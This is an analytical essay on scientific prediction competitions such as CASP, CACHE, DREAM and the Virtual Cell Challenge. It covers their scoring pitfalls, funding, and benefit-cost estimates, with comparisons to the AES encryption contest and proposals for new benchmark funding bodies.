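- *Antibodies and their targets.* An antibody and the molecule it binds have not evolved together over millions of years, so their sequences contain few matching mutations. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30 percent of all complexes were highly challenging, especially those with antibodies, and each group got only about a quarter of these right.
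- *RNA.* There were 42 targets. When no similar structure was known, nearly all the models were poor, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Models usually had the standard pairs of RNA's building blocks right, but very few of the unusual pairs that help determine the overall shape.
- *Proteins with several shapes.* The assessors counted 5 partial successes among 10 targets, but only one of these included an accurate model of a shape that nobody had seen before.

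The results for drug-like molecules, called ligands, were mixed. Two drug companies supplied 228 unpublished structures of ligands attached to proteins. The organisers ran AlphaFold 3, a 2024 version that also handles ligands and RNA, for comparison, and it did better than every competing group, with a median error of just over 1 Å. Researchers usually count an error under 2.5 Å as a success. But Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist deciding which compound to make next would want 1 Å, and only about half the predictions were that accurate.

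This test was narrower than the number of examples suggests, because one protein, autotaxin, accounted for 189 of the 228 structures. The archive already contained structures of autotaxin with other ligands. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate study in which accuracy fell sharply for unfamiliar complexes.

Groups also had to rank ligands by how strongly they bind. The assessors used Kendall's τ, which compares every possible pair of ligands:

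τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The score was 0.42, meaning about 71 percent of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The organisers then gave everyone the measured structures and asked them to try again. The results did not improve, so structure prediction was not the main obstacle. A contest that scored only positions could have misled drug developers about how useful the methods were.

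Most of the successful entries in 2024 used some version of AlphaFold. Groups improved on it slightly by finding better sets of related sequences or by generating thousands of models and choosing among them, but the organisers said none had "really left the AlphaFolds in the dust". To find out which of these steps mattered, the organisers asked groups to submit an extra model based on the same supplied set of sequences. The assessors criticised the experiment's design, and too few groups took part for them to learn much, which left CASP better at ranking variations on AlphaFold than at explaining why their results differed.

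### CASP17 goes looking for failure

For the 2026 round, the organisers chose categories where deep learning had disappointed. The Protein Structure Prediction Center lists six, including immune complexes, which have their own category for the first time. Three others cover ligands, RNA and DNA, and molecules with several shapes. A fifth covers difficult proteins, which are very large, sit in cell membranes or have few known relatives. The organisers dropped single proteins from the sixth, error estimation, because programs already estimated their own errors reliably for those.

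The organisers also made the test more realistic by first releasing each protein without saying how many copies of each chain its complex contained, which a biologist might not know either. They supplied the number in a second stage so the assessors could see how much it helped.

In its call for targets, CASP gave laboratories a rule of thumb. A structure that AlphaFold 3 could model well was probably too easy, but "if it struggles, we want it". This directs effort towards unsolved problems but makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose AlphaFold 3 and a rival each solve 60 percent of targets, and their successes are independent. If laboratories submit only the targets that AlphaFold 3 gets wrong, the rival will still solve 60 percent and AlphaFold 3 will solve none. To the extent that laboratories followed the rule, the round will exaggerate the advantage of any method that fails on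 different targets from AlphaFold 3. Its scores will also look worse than those of earlier rounds for reasons unrelated to the quality of the methods.

The organisers acknowledged that such targets are harder to find. They had obtained 1,300 targets over sixteen rounds, but many would not have qualified. CASP's running count during the season listed 35 RNA targets, 31 proteins and 269 registered groups, so interest had not faded with the original problem.

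The results meeting opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), in *Chinese research team takes several first places in international protein structure contest*, reported for the news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for single proteins, for predicting the number of chains, and for protein complexes, including immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and then chooses among their models.

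The supercomputer centre supplied this information about its own team and gave rankings without scores. The organisers wanted to know whether anyone could now predict immune complexes reliably. Rankings alone don't show this, because a team can come first by getting a third of the complexes right if everyone else gets a quarter. The assessors measure success by how close the models came to the experimental structures, which they evaluate separately from the ranking.

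Combining programs addresses a known weakness. In 2024, most individual methods failed often on ligand targets, but for almost every target at least one group submitted an accurate model. A program that could identify the best model for each target would have outperformed every individual method.

Some progress now happens outside CASP. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, announced in February 2026 that its new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult ligand benchmark. For RNA, *AI model accurately predicts RNA's three-dimensional structure with less data* (Zhang, 2026) describes RNAbpFlow, a program from Virginia Tech. Without using a database of related sequences, it found the right structure for 12 of 14 molecules in a blind test, compared with 8 for AlphaFold 3. Its developers planned to enter CASP17. The 2024 results therefore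 understate what the best methods can do today. CASP requires entrants to describe their methods, so a company that keeps its system private has less reason to enter than an academic group does.

### Finding drugs one test tube at a time

CACHE, a series of contests organised from Toronto, applies CASP's approach to an earlier stage of drug discovery. Teams receive a protein linked to a disease and choose commercially available molecules they expect to bind to it. The organisers buy the molecules and test them in a laboratory.

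*CACHE Challenge #1* (Li, Ackloo and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first contest, which used part of a protein associated with Parkinson's disease that no known molecule bound to. Twenty-three teams chose a total of 1,955 molecules, and 73 passed the first test. The teams then selected similar molecules for a second round. After further checks, only seven distinct types of molecule remained, and all bound weakly. The successful teams had used very different methods, and those that used machine learning did about as well as those that tried huge numbers of molecules by brute force.

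This was a useful corrective to optimistic claims about AI and drugs, but a poor way to rank methods. Each team could choose up to 100 molecules. Suppose two teams each choose 100, one with a method that picks binders 1 percent of the time and the other with a method that does so 2 percent of the time. The second method is twice as good, but the first will find at least as many binders about 39 percent of the time. CASP has less of this problem because a half-right protein model gets partial credit, whereas nearly every molecule in CACHE scores zero.

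CASP and CACHE can help each other. One of CACHE's molecules became a CASP target in 2024. It was the only target in that round that represented a search for a new kind of drug, and one group predicted its position accurately.

### Biology without a complete answer key

DREAM, a series of biology contests that began in the mid-2000s, shows the difficulty of scoring predictions against an incomplete answer key. *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (Marbach et al., 2012) describes one of its best-known contests, in which teams tried to work out which genes control which others. For the bacterium *E. coli*, the organisers compared the predictions with a database of known links, but a predicted link missing from the database could be either a mistake or a discovery.

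Marbach and colleagues combined the teams' predictions and tested 53 previously unknown links in the laboratory. An assessor with only the database would have marked all 53 as wrong, but the experiments supported 23 of them. No single method was best on every dataset, while the combined predictions did consistently well. This finding was valuable, but it did not give researchers the kind of obvious winner to build on that contact prediction had provided at CASP.

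A later DREAM contest, held in 2022 on predicting gene activity from DNA, had better conditions because one type of experiment could produce the data in bulk. The organisers did not have to wait for other laboratories to build an archive. They had measured the activity of millions of random DNA sequences in yeast, which gave them a large training set and as many hidden answers as they needed. The best entries went on to beat existing methods on separate data from fruit flies and humans.

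### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, launched the Virtual Cell Challenge in June 2025, explicitly to repeat CASP's success. A "virtual cell" would be a program that predicts how a living cell responds to a change. Entrants in the first contest had to predict how silencing one gene affects the activity of all the others.

The institute silenced 300 genes, one at a time, in human embryonic stem cells. It released the results for 150 as training data, used 50 for a live leaderboard and kept 100 for the final ranking. Withholding those 100 protected the final ranking from adaptive reuse, as Kaggle's sealed data does. However, the institute used only one kind of cell, so the test could not show whether a method would work in liver or brain cells.

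Deciding what counted as a good prediction was harder. The organisers combined three measures:

- whether a program identified the genes whose activity really changed
- whether its prediction for one silenced gene was closer to that gene's true effect than to the effects of other silenced genes
- the average size of the error across all genes

A program can do well on one of these measures by sacrificing another. Take two silenced genes, A and B, and their effects on just two other genes. The distance between a prediction and an effect is the sum of the two differences:

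| | Effect on first gene | Effect on second gene | Distance from A's true effect | Distance from B's true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of silencing A | +3 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| True effect of silencing B | +0.5 | +0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Cautious prediction for A | +0.2 | −0.1 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| Same prediction × 100 | +20 | −10 | 24 | 30 |

The cautious prediction has the right directions but is closer to B, so it fails the second measure. Multiplying it by 100 brings it closer to A, so it passes. But the average error rises from 2.85 to 12, and the multiplication adds no information about cells. This trick improves a team's total if the scoring rules limit how many points the team can lose for large errors. Organisers can guard against it by disqualifying any entry that does worse than a simple baseline on one of the measures.

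Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep learning methods for predicting the effects of altered genes with simple methods, such as adding up the separate effects of two genes. None of the seven did better. The contest therefore began at a stage like CASP's in 1994, when a fair test was most useful for showing how little worked. It can show whether the field is advancing only after researchers have repeated it with comparable data and measures.

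The organisers also made code submission optional, because much of the research takes place in companies and they wanted as many entrants as possible. Arc's rule probably attracted more competitors, but it allowed winners to keep their methods secret, which CASP guards against by requiring abstracts.

### What protein structure had that other problems lack

Protein structure prediction combined four advantages that are uncommon elsewhere:

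| Problem | Clear answer | New hidden answers | Meaningful score | Public archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | Usually one main shape | Dozens each round from other laboratories | Closeness to the measured shape | More than 200,000 structures |
| RNA | Often no single stable shape | 42 targets in 2024 | Overall shape, though unusual pairs matter too | Small: 116 RNA-only structures added in 2024 |
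| Molecules that bind (CACHE) | Yes, once someone has tested them | Organisers must buy and test each molecule | Too few successes to rank teams well | Often nothing for a new target |
| Response to a silenced gene | An average over cells that vary | Organisers must run a new experiment | Several measures that can conflict | Growing, but uneven across cell types |

These conditions come mainly from one success, and it is easy to find reasons for a success afterwards. They were also not sufficient, since CASP had all four during its long plateau. They are more useful for predicting where a contest will struggle than for guaranteeing success.

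Hidden answers have become harder to supply as AI systems train on more data. *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang) reports that general-purpose models can now beat the best automated methods of the early CASP rounds on the same task, but argues that the models are remembering structures that have been public for decades. An old CASP round can no longer serve as a blind test for a model that may have trained on the answers. *RNA Puzzles* (Miao, 2026), a talk about a long-running series of blind RNA tests, also treats leaked data as a real risk and proposes separating structures that resemble known ones from those that do not.

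Money can supply some of the missing conditions. OpenBind, a British project, aims to measure 500,000 structures of proteins with ligands in five years. Colbert (2026) reports in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* that OpenBind has released 717 new structures for testing prediction programs. That is about 0.14 percent of the goal, but three times as many as the drug companies gave CASP in 2024.

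Some organisers now produce the answers as part of the contest. *"Yangtze River Cup" global AI protein design challenge launches* (Jiang, 2026) describes a Chinese contest that began in September 2026. Teams design small proteins that should bind to chosen targets, and the organisers will make and test at least 5,000 of them for free. They plan to use the results to choose the winners and build a benchmark. This is a promising model for problems with no archive of existing data, because the failed designs also become training data. It works only where a laboratory can get a clear result quickly and cheaply. Testing cannot settle what a virtual cell should predict, because researchers first have to agree on which features of a cell matter.

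## 2017–2026: What competitions cost public funders and what they returned

Unlike CACHE, CASP gets its answers free from laboratories that were going to measure the structures anyway, which has kept it cheap. In recent years it cost American taxpayers about $639,000 a year. Their return is far less certain, because it depends mostly on how much of AlphaFold's value can be credited to CASP.

### CASP's bill

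The money came from one National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant to the University of California, Davis, to run the contest's infrastructure. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* records an award of $638,990 for the 2024 financial year, the grant's thirteenth year. NIH (2021) and NIH (2023) record the same amount for two other years, and NIH (2020) records $638,701. If the earlier years cost about as much, the total since 2012 is about $8.3 million, less than the $9.8 million that DARPA spent on its 2005 desert race, including the prize.

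The grant covers registering teams, finding targets, processing predictions, writing scoring software and supplying the assessors with data. The 2024 round had more than 150 targets, so two years of funding come to about $8,500 per target.

Most of the resources that go into a round do not appear in NIH's records. The table gives rough values for them, assuming that a researcher costs $150,000 a year and that each of 100 groups spends three months of one person's time on its entry.

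| Resource | Cost per round | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NIH grant | $1.3 million | Two years at the recent amount |
| Competitors' time | $3.8 million | 100 groups, three months each |
| Assessors' time | $0.4 million | Five teams, six months each |
| Targets | Near zero, or $15 million | 150 structures at $100,000 each if CASP had to commission them |

Excluding the cost of the targets, the total is about $5.4 million, four times what NIH pays. Competitors might have spent the same months improving their methods anyway, so the true cost could be lower. Other countries also pay much of this cost. According to the Protein Structure Prediction Center, the assessors for the 2026 round work in the United States, Britain, Switzerland, Poland and France.

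The targets are the hardest item to value. If laboratories would have measured the same structures without CASP, it adds only some paperwork and a delay in publication. But in a field without such laboratories, a contest's organizers would have to pay the whole $15 million, so CASP's budget is a poor guide to the cost of a similar contest.

### A lapsed grant and a gift from Google

CASP's NIH grant lapsed when its project period ended on 31 May 2025. That year, *Science* and the health news site STAT reported that CASP's staff had received layoff notices and that Google DeepMind had made a one-time gift to keep the contest going. The federal government spends nearly $150 billion a year on research and development, about 235,000 times CASP's annual grant.

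The reported annual figure was about $800,000, but NIH's records, which show $639,000, are better evidence of what the agency awarded. The larger number may have been CASP's whole budget or the amount it needed for the next period. Inflation could account for most of the difference, because the award stayed flat from 2020 to 2024 while American consumer prices rose by about a fifth. Restoring the grant's 2020 purchasing power would have taken about $775,000 by 2024. No published breakdown confirms either explanation.

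It is also unclear who paid for the 2026 round, CASP17. The Protein Structure Prediction Center still says it is sponsored by the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS). Bigler notes that this part of NIH supported CASP through the lapsed grant. The Center's statement does not show whether NIH had resumed payments, or how much of the round DeepMind's gift covered.

The gift meant that Google owned CASP's most famous competitor and also helped fund CASP. Scored competitions had seen this overlap before, when Google and Facebook sponsored the ImageNet competition and a Google team won it in 2014. CASP is better protected than most contests against a sponsor who wants a better score, because its independent assessors compare predictions with measurements that the sponsor does not control.

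A sponsor could more easily influence which problems CASP chooses, which programs it uses as a baseline, and whether the contest continues at all. John Jumper of DeepMind sits on CASP's seven-member scientific advisory board, but so do David Baker and other researchers who develop rival methods. The organisers chose the categories for 2026 largely because programs such as AlphaFold had done badly in them, so the choice does not look like a favour to DeepMind. But a company that wants to improve its program benefits when experts publish a list of the program's failures.

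A single gift gives the donor less power than a yearly payment it can threaten to withdraw, but organisers who hope for a second gift still have a reason to avoid offending the donor. They could reduce this problem by publishing the amount and terms, taking money from several companies, and keeping donors out of decisions on targets, metrics and assessors. Public money would remove the conflict of interest that arises when a donor also competes, but it can also stop, as the events of 2025 showed.

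### What the Protein Data Bank is worth

The largest public contribution to AlphaFold was the archive of measured structures. The National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and three NIH institutes, including NIGMS, support RCSB PDB, which runs the archive's American operation. RCSB PDB estimates that replacing the archive's contents would cost more than $23 billion. A 2017 analysis at Rutgers University put the figure at $12 billion.

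RCSB PDB's *Impact* multiplies the number of structures, then over 200,000, by an average of $100,000 each to get more than $20 billion. This is a reasonable estimate of what the experiments cost, but not of what the structures are worth, because it assigns the same value to structures that led to important drugs and structures that almost no one has used.

Not every structure in the archive would need to be replaced, because some are repeated measurements of the same protein. The archive holds about 130,000 unique protein structures, according to Hill and Stein's study of AlphaFold, discussed below. Replacing one of each would cost about $13 billion. Repeated measurements can still be valuable when each shows the protein with a different drug attached. OpenFold reached nearly full accuracy when trained on 10,000 protein chains, which would cost about $1 billion to replace at the same price.

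The same method gives an absurd result when applied to AlphaFold's own output. DeepMind and its partners have released more than 200 million predicted structures. The method would value them at $20 trillion, the cost of measuring them by experiment, although no one would have paid for most of those experiments.

RCSB PDB also claims an annual return of more than 1,500 times its federal funding. The archive's staff check, store and distribute structures, but other grants and companies pay for measuring them. The claimed return therefore probably includes much of the value that experimenters and users created. Without the archive, many of the structures would still exist, but they would be scattered, inconsistent and harder to use. An evaluation of the archive's own budget should measure the value of avoiding that, which could be very large.

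### What AlphaFold changed in research

The best evidence on AlphaFold's effects comes from *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, by the economists Hill and Stein (2026). The paper compares proteins that had a measured structure when DeepMind released its predictions in July 2021 with the majority that did not. AlphaFold supplied a great deal of new information about the proteins without a measured structure and little about the others. If AlphaFold affected biology, research on the proteins without a measured structure should have grown relative to research on the rest.

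Hill and Stein tested this on 570,000 proteins from an expert-maintained database. Only 8 percent had a measured structure before AlphaFold's predictions. Basic research on the proteins without one rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the others. Papers on these proteins were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which supports the view that the predictions caused the increase.

A relative increase does not measure growth in the total. Suppose researchers write 100 papers a year on solved proteins and 100 on unsolved ones, and then ten papers move from the solved group to the unsolved group. The unsolved proteins now have 110 papers and the solved ones 90, a relative increase of 22 percent with no additional papers. Moving attention to neglected proteins may be valuable in itself. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found a similar shift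 in experimental work. They tracked 245,396 measured structures and report that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold's release.

Two other findings make it harder to estimate the program's monetary value. Researchers have kept measuring structures at almost the same rate as before AlphaFold, so it has not yet saved the cost of the experiments. They use its predictions as starting points for interpreting their data, which helps most with proteins unlike any already in the archive. Hill and Stein also found no increase in early tests of possible drugs against the newly predicted proteins. Those results are noisy and cover only three years, and drug companies often keep such tests private.

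A second study gives larger and more flattering numbers. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, analysed 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures for the Innovation Growth Lab, a research organisation. They followed citations from three AlphaFold papers and compared the work that built on them with ordinary structural biology and with other leading advances in the field. Their main estimates for work linked to AlphaFold, relative to the ordinary baseline, were:

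- 45 to 49 percent more submissions of measured structures
- 2.5 percent more publications for individual researchers and 5.1 percent more for laboratories
- about twice the likelihood that a clinical article would cite a paper
- 22.6 to 34.2 percent greater likelihood of a citation in a patent

The first result seems to conflict with Hill and Stein's finding that the total number of new structures hardly changed. Both could be right if AlphaFold's users were already more productive than other researchers, a pattern of adoption that Hill and Stein cite Yu as having found. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson reduced this problem by matching researchers with similar records. But they could not match them on their plans, and a laboratory about to start an ambitious project has more reason than others to try a new tool.

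DeepMind supported this study too. The Innovation Growth Lab acknowledges the support and describes its work as independent. Google DeepMind (2025) repeats the findings on patents and clinical articles, which compare AlphaFold with "typical works in structural biology". The full study also compares AlphaFold with other leading advances, which had about the same effect on patents. The lab later called AlphaFold's effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed".

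DeepMind also says that more than 200,000 papers "incorporated elements of AlphaFold 2" in their methods, and that more than 35,000 cite it. If both counts are right, most of those 200,000 papers do not cite AlphaFold directly. The study counts indirect influence through chains of citations, so a paper can qualify by using a method from another paper that built on AlphaFold. This is a legitimate way to trace influence, but it is weak evidence of how much AlphaFold contributed to each paper.

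### Dividing the credit

None of these studies estimates AlphaFold's value in dollars. To show how much the division of credit matters, we assume that its benefits were worth $10 billion in 2020, the year it won CASP. The results below are proportional to this figure.

CASP's costs began in 1994, long before these benefits. If NIH's recent grant is typical of every year from 1994 to 2020, taxpayers spent about $17 million. Adding 7 percent a year, the rate that OMB sets for public investment, brings the total to $48 million by 2020. Including the time of competitors and assessors raises it to about $200 million.

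CASP could get credit for a share of AlphaFold's value or for making it arrive sooner. If a stream of benefits worth V starts one year earlier, the gain is:

V − V/1.07 = 0.065V

So at this discount rate, one year of acceleration is worth as much as 6.5 percent of the credit.

| Credit given to CASP | Value | Benefit-cost ratio, grant only | Ratio with participants' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $10 million | 0.2 | 0.05 |
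| 1 percent | $100 million | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 percent | $1 billion | 21 | 5.0 |
| One year earlier | $654 million | 14 | 3.3 |

On these assumptions, CASP would have repaid the grant if it brought AlphaFold forward by 26 days, and a speed-up of under four months would have repaid all its costs. A speed-up of that size seems quite likely, given how much CASP had shaped the problem before DeepMind arrived. But if AlphaFold is worth only $1 billion, CASP would need to have brought it forward by almost nine months to repay the grant and by more than three years to repay all the costs. The case for CASP is then much weaker, at least if it rests on AlphaFold alone.

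The calculation also covers only a contest already known to have succeeded. A funder choosing a new one has to allow for the chance that nothing like AlphaFold will follow. If one contest in twenty produces such a success, the expected ratio for one year of acceleration falls from 14 to 0.7.

CASP may also have paid for itself by ending work on failing methods sooner, the benefit that Moult described to Chen. The annual grant would pay for about four researchers. If CASP kept four people a year from working on failing methods, and they did useful work that cost the same instead, it would have covered its cost to NIH even without counting AlphaFold. Counting everyone's time, it would need to do this for about 18 people a year, in a field with more than 100 active groups. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by surveying CASP's participants about what they would have done without it.

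### The encryption standard and its 1,976-to-1 ratio

The highest published return for any competition comes from NIST's contest for an encryption standard, a method of scrambling data so that only someone with the right key can read it. By the mid-1990s, faster computers were making the government's existing standard vulnerable, so in 1997 NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a replacement. Experts from government, universities and companies spent three years trying to break the 15 candidates. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, a Belgian design, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) the next year. AES now protects bank transactions, online shopping and classified data.

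In *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017*, Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018) estimated for NIST what AES had returned. They surveyed organisations that used or produced encryption systems, and asked what they would have spent without AES. Savings could come from faster processing, fewer security breaches and not having to make incompatible systems work together. Scott had also helped to write NIST's guide to such studies.

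Of 169 respondents, 74 gave enough information to calculate a benefit. Leech and colleagues then extrapolated twice:

| Who benefits | Benefits | NIST's costs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 respondents with usable figures | $875 million | $30.6 million | 29 |
| All 169 respondents | $8.9 billion | $127 million | 70 |
| Seven sectors of the economy | $250.6 billion | $127 million | 1,976 |

The first row gives values as of 1996, and the others add 7 percent a year up to 2017. This makes the amounts look very different but does not affect the ratios.

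In the first extrapolation, a statistical model predicted the missing benefits from each respondent's industry and role. In 2017 values, the first row comes to about $49 million per respondent with usable figures. The model's predictions for the other 95 must then have averaged about $56 million, so it predicted larger benefits, on average, for respondents who had not given enough information to calculate any.

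The second extrapolation, which assumed that a sector's benefits were proportional to its number of employees, has a much greater effect. In health care, 13 respondents worked for organisations with about 90,000 employees, or 0.45 percent of the sector's workers, and had estimated benefits of $555 million. Leech and colleagues divided this by 0.0045 and got $124 billion. Half of the benefit to the economy therefore comes from 13 responses, and without health care the ratio would be about 995. The survey reached many people through security associations, whose members probably cared more about encryption than the average clinic.

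NIST announced the result as a "minimum" benefit of $250 billion. Leech and colleagues also call it a lower bound, because they left out sectors with fewer than ten respondents and benefits that people could not quantify. But those omissions guarantee a minimum only if the estimates for the included sectors are not too high.

### A ratio for the standard, not the contest

The ratio of 1,976 compares the benefits of two decades of using AES with costs that include NIST's work on testing products and updating the standard, so even if it were accurate, it would not measure the return on holding a competition. More than three-quarters of NIST's spending came after 2001.

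The study's yearly figures allow a rough separation of the competition's benefits from those of adopting the standard. Leech and colleagues attribute the benefits before 2002 to the competition itself, because it saved companies and researchers some of their own development costs. For the 74 respondents, these early benefits were worth $10.2 million in 1996 values, while NIST's costs up to 2001 were worth $11.2 million, a ratio of 0.9. Nearly all of the measured return therefore came from adoption. The ratio understates the competition's value, since its purpose was to find a standard that people would use later.

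Adoption was slow. Private companies in the survey started using AES in 2010 on average, and more than 80 percent of the 74 respondents' benefits, before discounting, came from 2010 onwards. A substitute might have existed by then. The study discusses Camellia, a similar Japanese design that appeared in 2000 and gained international approval in 2005. If an equally good and equally costly alternative had taken over in 2006, only the benefits from earlier years could be credited to AES. On the yearly figures up to 2005, the most conservative ratio falls from 29 to 5.4.

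The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2019), similarly questions whether the benefits reach billions of dollars, because cryptographers would have produced other algorithms that people accepted and used. He nevertheless agrees that a trusted common standard is worth far more than it cost. However, some experts interviewed by Leech and colleagues thought that none of the candidates would have existed without the contest, and American specialists suggested the same about Camellia.

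The main benefit of the open contest was probably trust in AES. Many countries might have resisted a design that the American government had chosen in private, but AES came from Belgium and had survived public attempts to break it. A committee could have picked the same algorithm for less money without gaining that acceptance. The ratio also leaves out much of the cost of this scrutiny. One estimate puts the National Security Agency's contribution alone at 13 person-years.

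### Compared with research in general

The benefit-cost ratios for AES are far above TREC's 3.35 to 5.07, but TREC has the higher internal rate of return because its benefits arrived sooner. TREC's lower estimate is 128 percent a year, while the most conservative estimate for AES is 81 percent. Both are below the 140 to 210 percent that Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated for nondefence research as a whole. Their study did not rely on surveys, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they give no reason to conclude from AES's ratio of 1,976 that competitions are exceptional investments.

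FAS's *Research Agenda*, which grew out of a February 2026 workshop of researchers and policymakers, says that estimates of the return on federal research vary widely with the method and the data. Competitions ought to be easier to study than most research, because they have dates, lists of participants and public scores. These records show who improved, but not how much the same people would have improved with an ordinary grant. Federal agencies have run hundreds of prize contests, but have mostly not used them to measure that difference.

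### A $50 million office for benchmarks

Some people have proposed a larger public role despite the lack of evidence. *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls for an office named Targeted Evaluations for Long-term Objectives in Science (TELOS). The office would pay outside groups to build AI benchmarks and contests in areas that companies neglect, and would publish the leaderboards itself.

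The pilot would last a year and employ about ten programme managers, possibly at NIST. Agencies and outside experts would choose five problems in the first three months. The five evaluations would each receive $5 million for labour, computing and prizes, and another $25 million would pay for staff, workshops and expert advice. The total would be $50 million, as much as CASP's NIH grant would provide over 78 years.

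The proposal is strongest for problems held back by a lack of data. IFP's main example is predicting from early results whether a drug will succeed in its final trials. Drug companies hold the relevant records in incompatible formats, and none has enough reason to build a shared dataset for everyone else. New trials would also supply outcomes that no model could have seen. It is unclear whether $5 million is enough to obtain and anonymise the companies' records.

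The case for public funding is weaker for general tests of AI. IFP notes that a few committed people can launch an influential benchmark and gives several examples from private groups, which suggests that public money is often unnecessary. IFP also reports that the best scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 2 to 25 percent within months, but models were improving at mathematics for many reasons besides the benchmark.

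TELOS would judge its pilot by whether it commissioned five evaluations, whether leading AI companies used them, and whether there were early signs of progress. An office could meet all three goals without producing anything of public value. Companies might adopt a benchmark because it suits their existing models, and any rise in scores might have happened anyway. Looking for early progress could also penalise good long-term choices, such as CASP's contact prediction category, which would have failed a one-year review.

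A better pilot would identify ten suitable problems and fund five chosen at random. The office could compare progress on both groups, keeping its tests for the unfunded five private. Ten problems are too few for a precise answer, but the comparison would be more informative than counting how many companies used the leaderboards. FAS mentions that the National Science Foundation has proposed a unit to study how science works. That unit could run the comparison.

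IFP's proposal does not name a committed funder, and it appeared in a collection of projects that still needed people to build them. It is unclear whether any agency has adopted it since.

### A consortium of referees

Conscience's *BEACON* describes a different plan, in which a consortium brings together the leaders of CASP, DREAM, CACHE and two other organisations. It would provide a common platform for running contests and a group that studies how to design them. The consortium's first subjects would include drug discovery, virtual cells and Alzheimer's disease.

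This could solve some of the problems CASP faced in 2025. Five contests with a shared platform need less software and fewer specialist staff than five separate ones, and money from several sources could keep a contest running between grants. The organisers also have decades of experience with leaks, bad metrics and missing answers, which a new government office would have to acquire.

The consortium's description gives no budget, however, so nobody can compare the cost with the likely savings. The consortium was still inviting philanthropists and organisations to become founding partners after CASP had reached its seventeenth round, and named no one who had agreed to pay. Merging the organisations' funding could also make a shortage more damaging, because it would affect every contest at once.

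BEACON's financing would raise the same question as DeepMind's gift. Each founding partner would get a seat on the governance committee and help direct the work, so a drug company or AI laboratory that joined could help govern contests that its own scientists enter. BEACON says it wants to be an "unbiased, trusted arbiter", but its description does not specify whether such a partner would have to stay out of decisions about those contests.

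An endowment would give donors less influence after the first payment. At a return of 4 percent above inflation, about $16 million would produce $639,000 a year indefinitely. The $50 million that IFP wants for a one-year pilot could endow three contests of CASP's size. They would have to be in fields where laboratories already produce the answers, because the endowments could not also pay for 150 new structures every two years.
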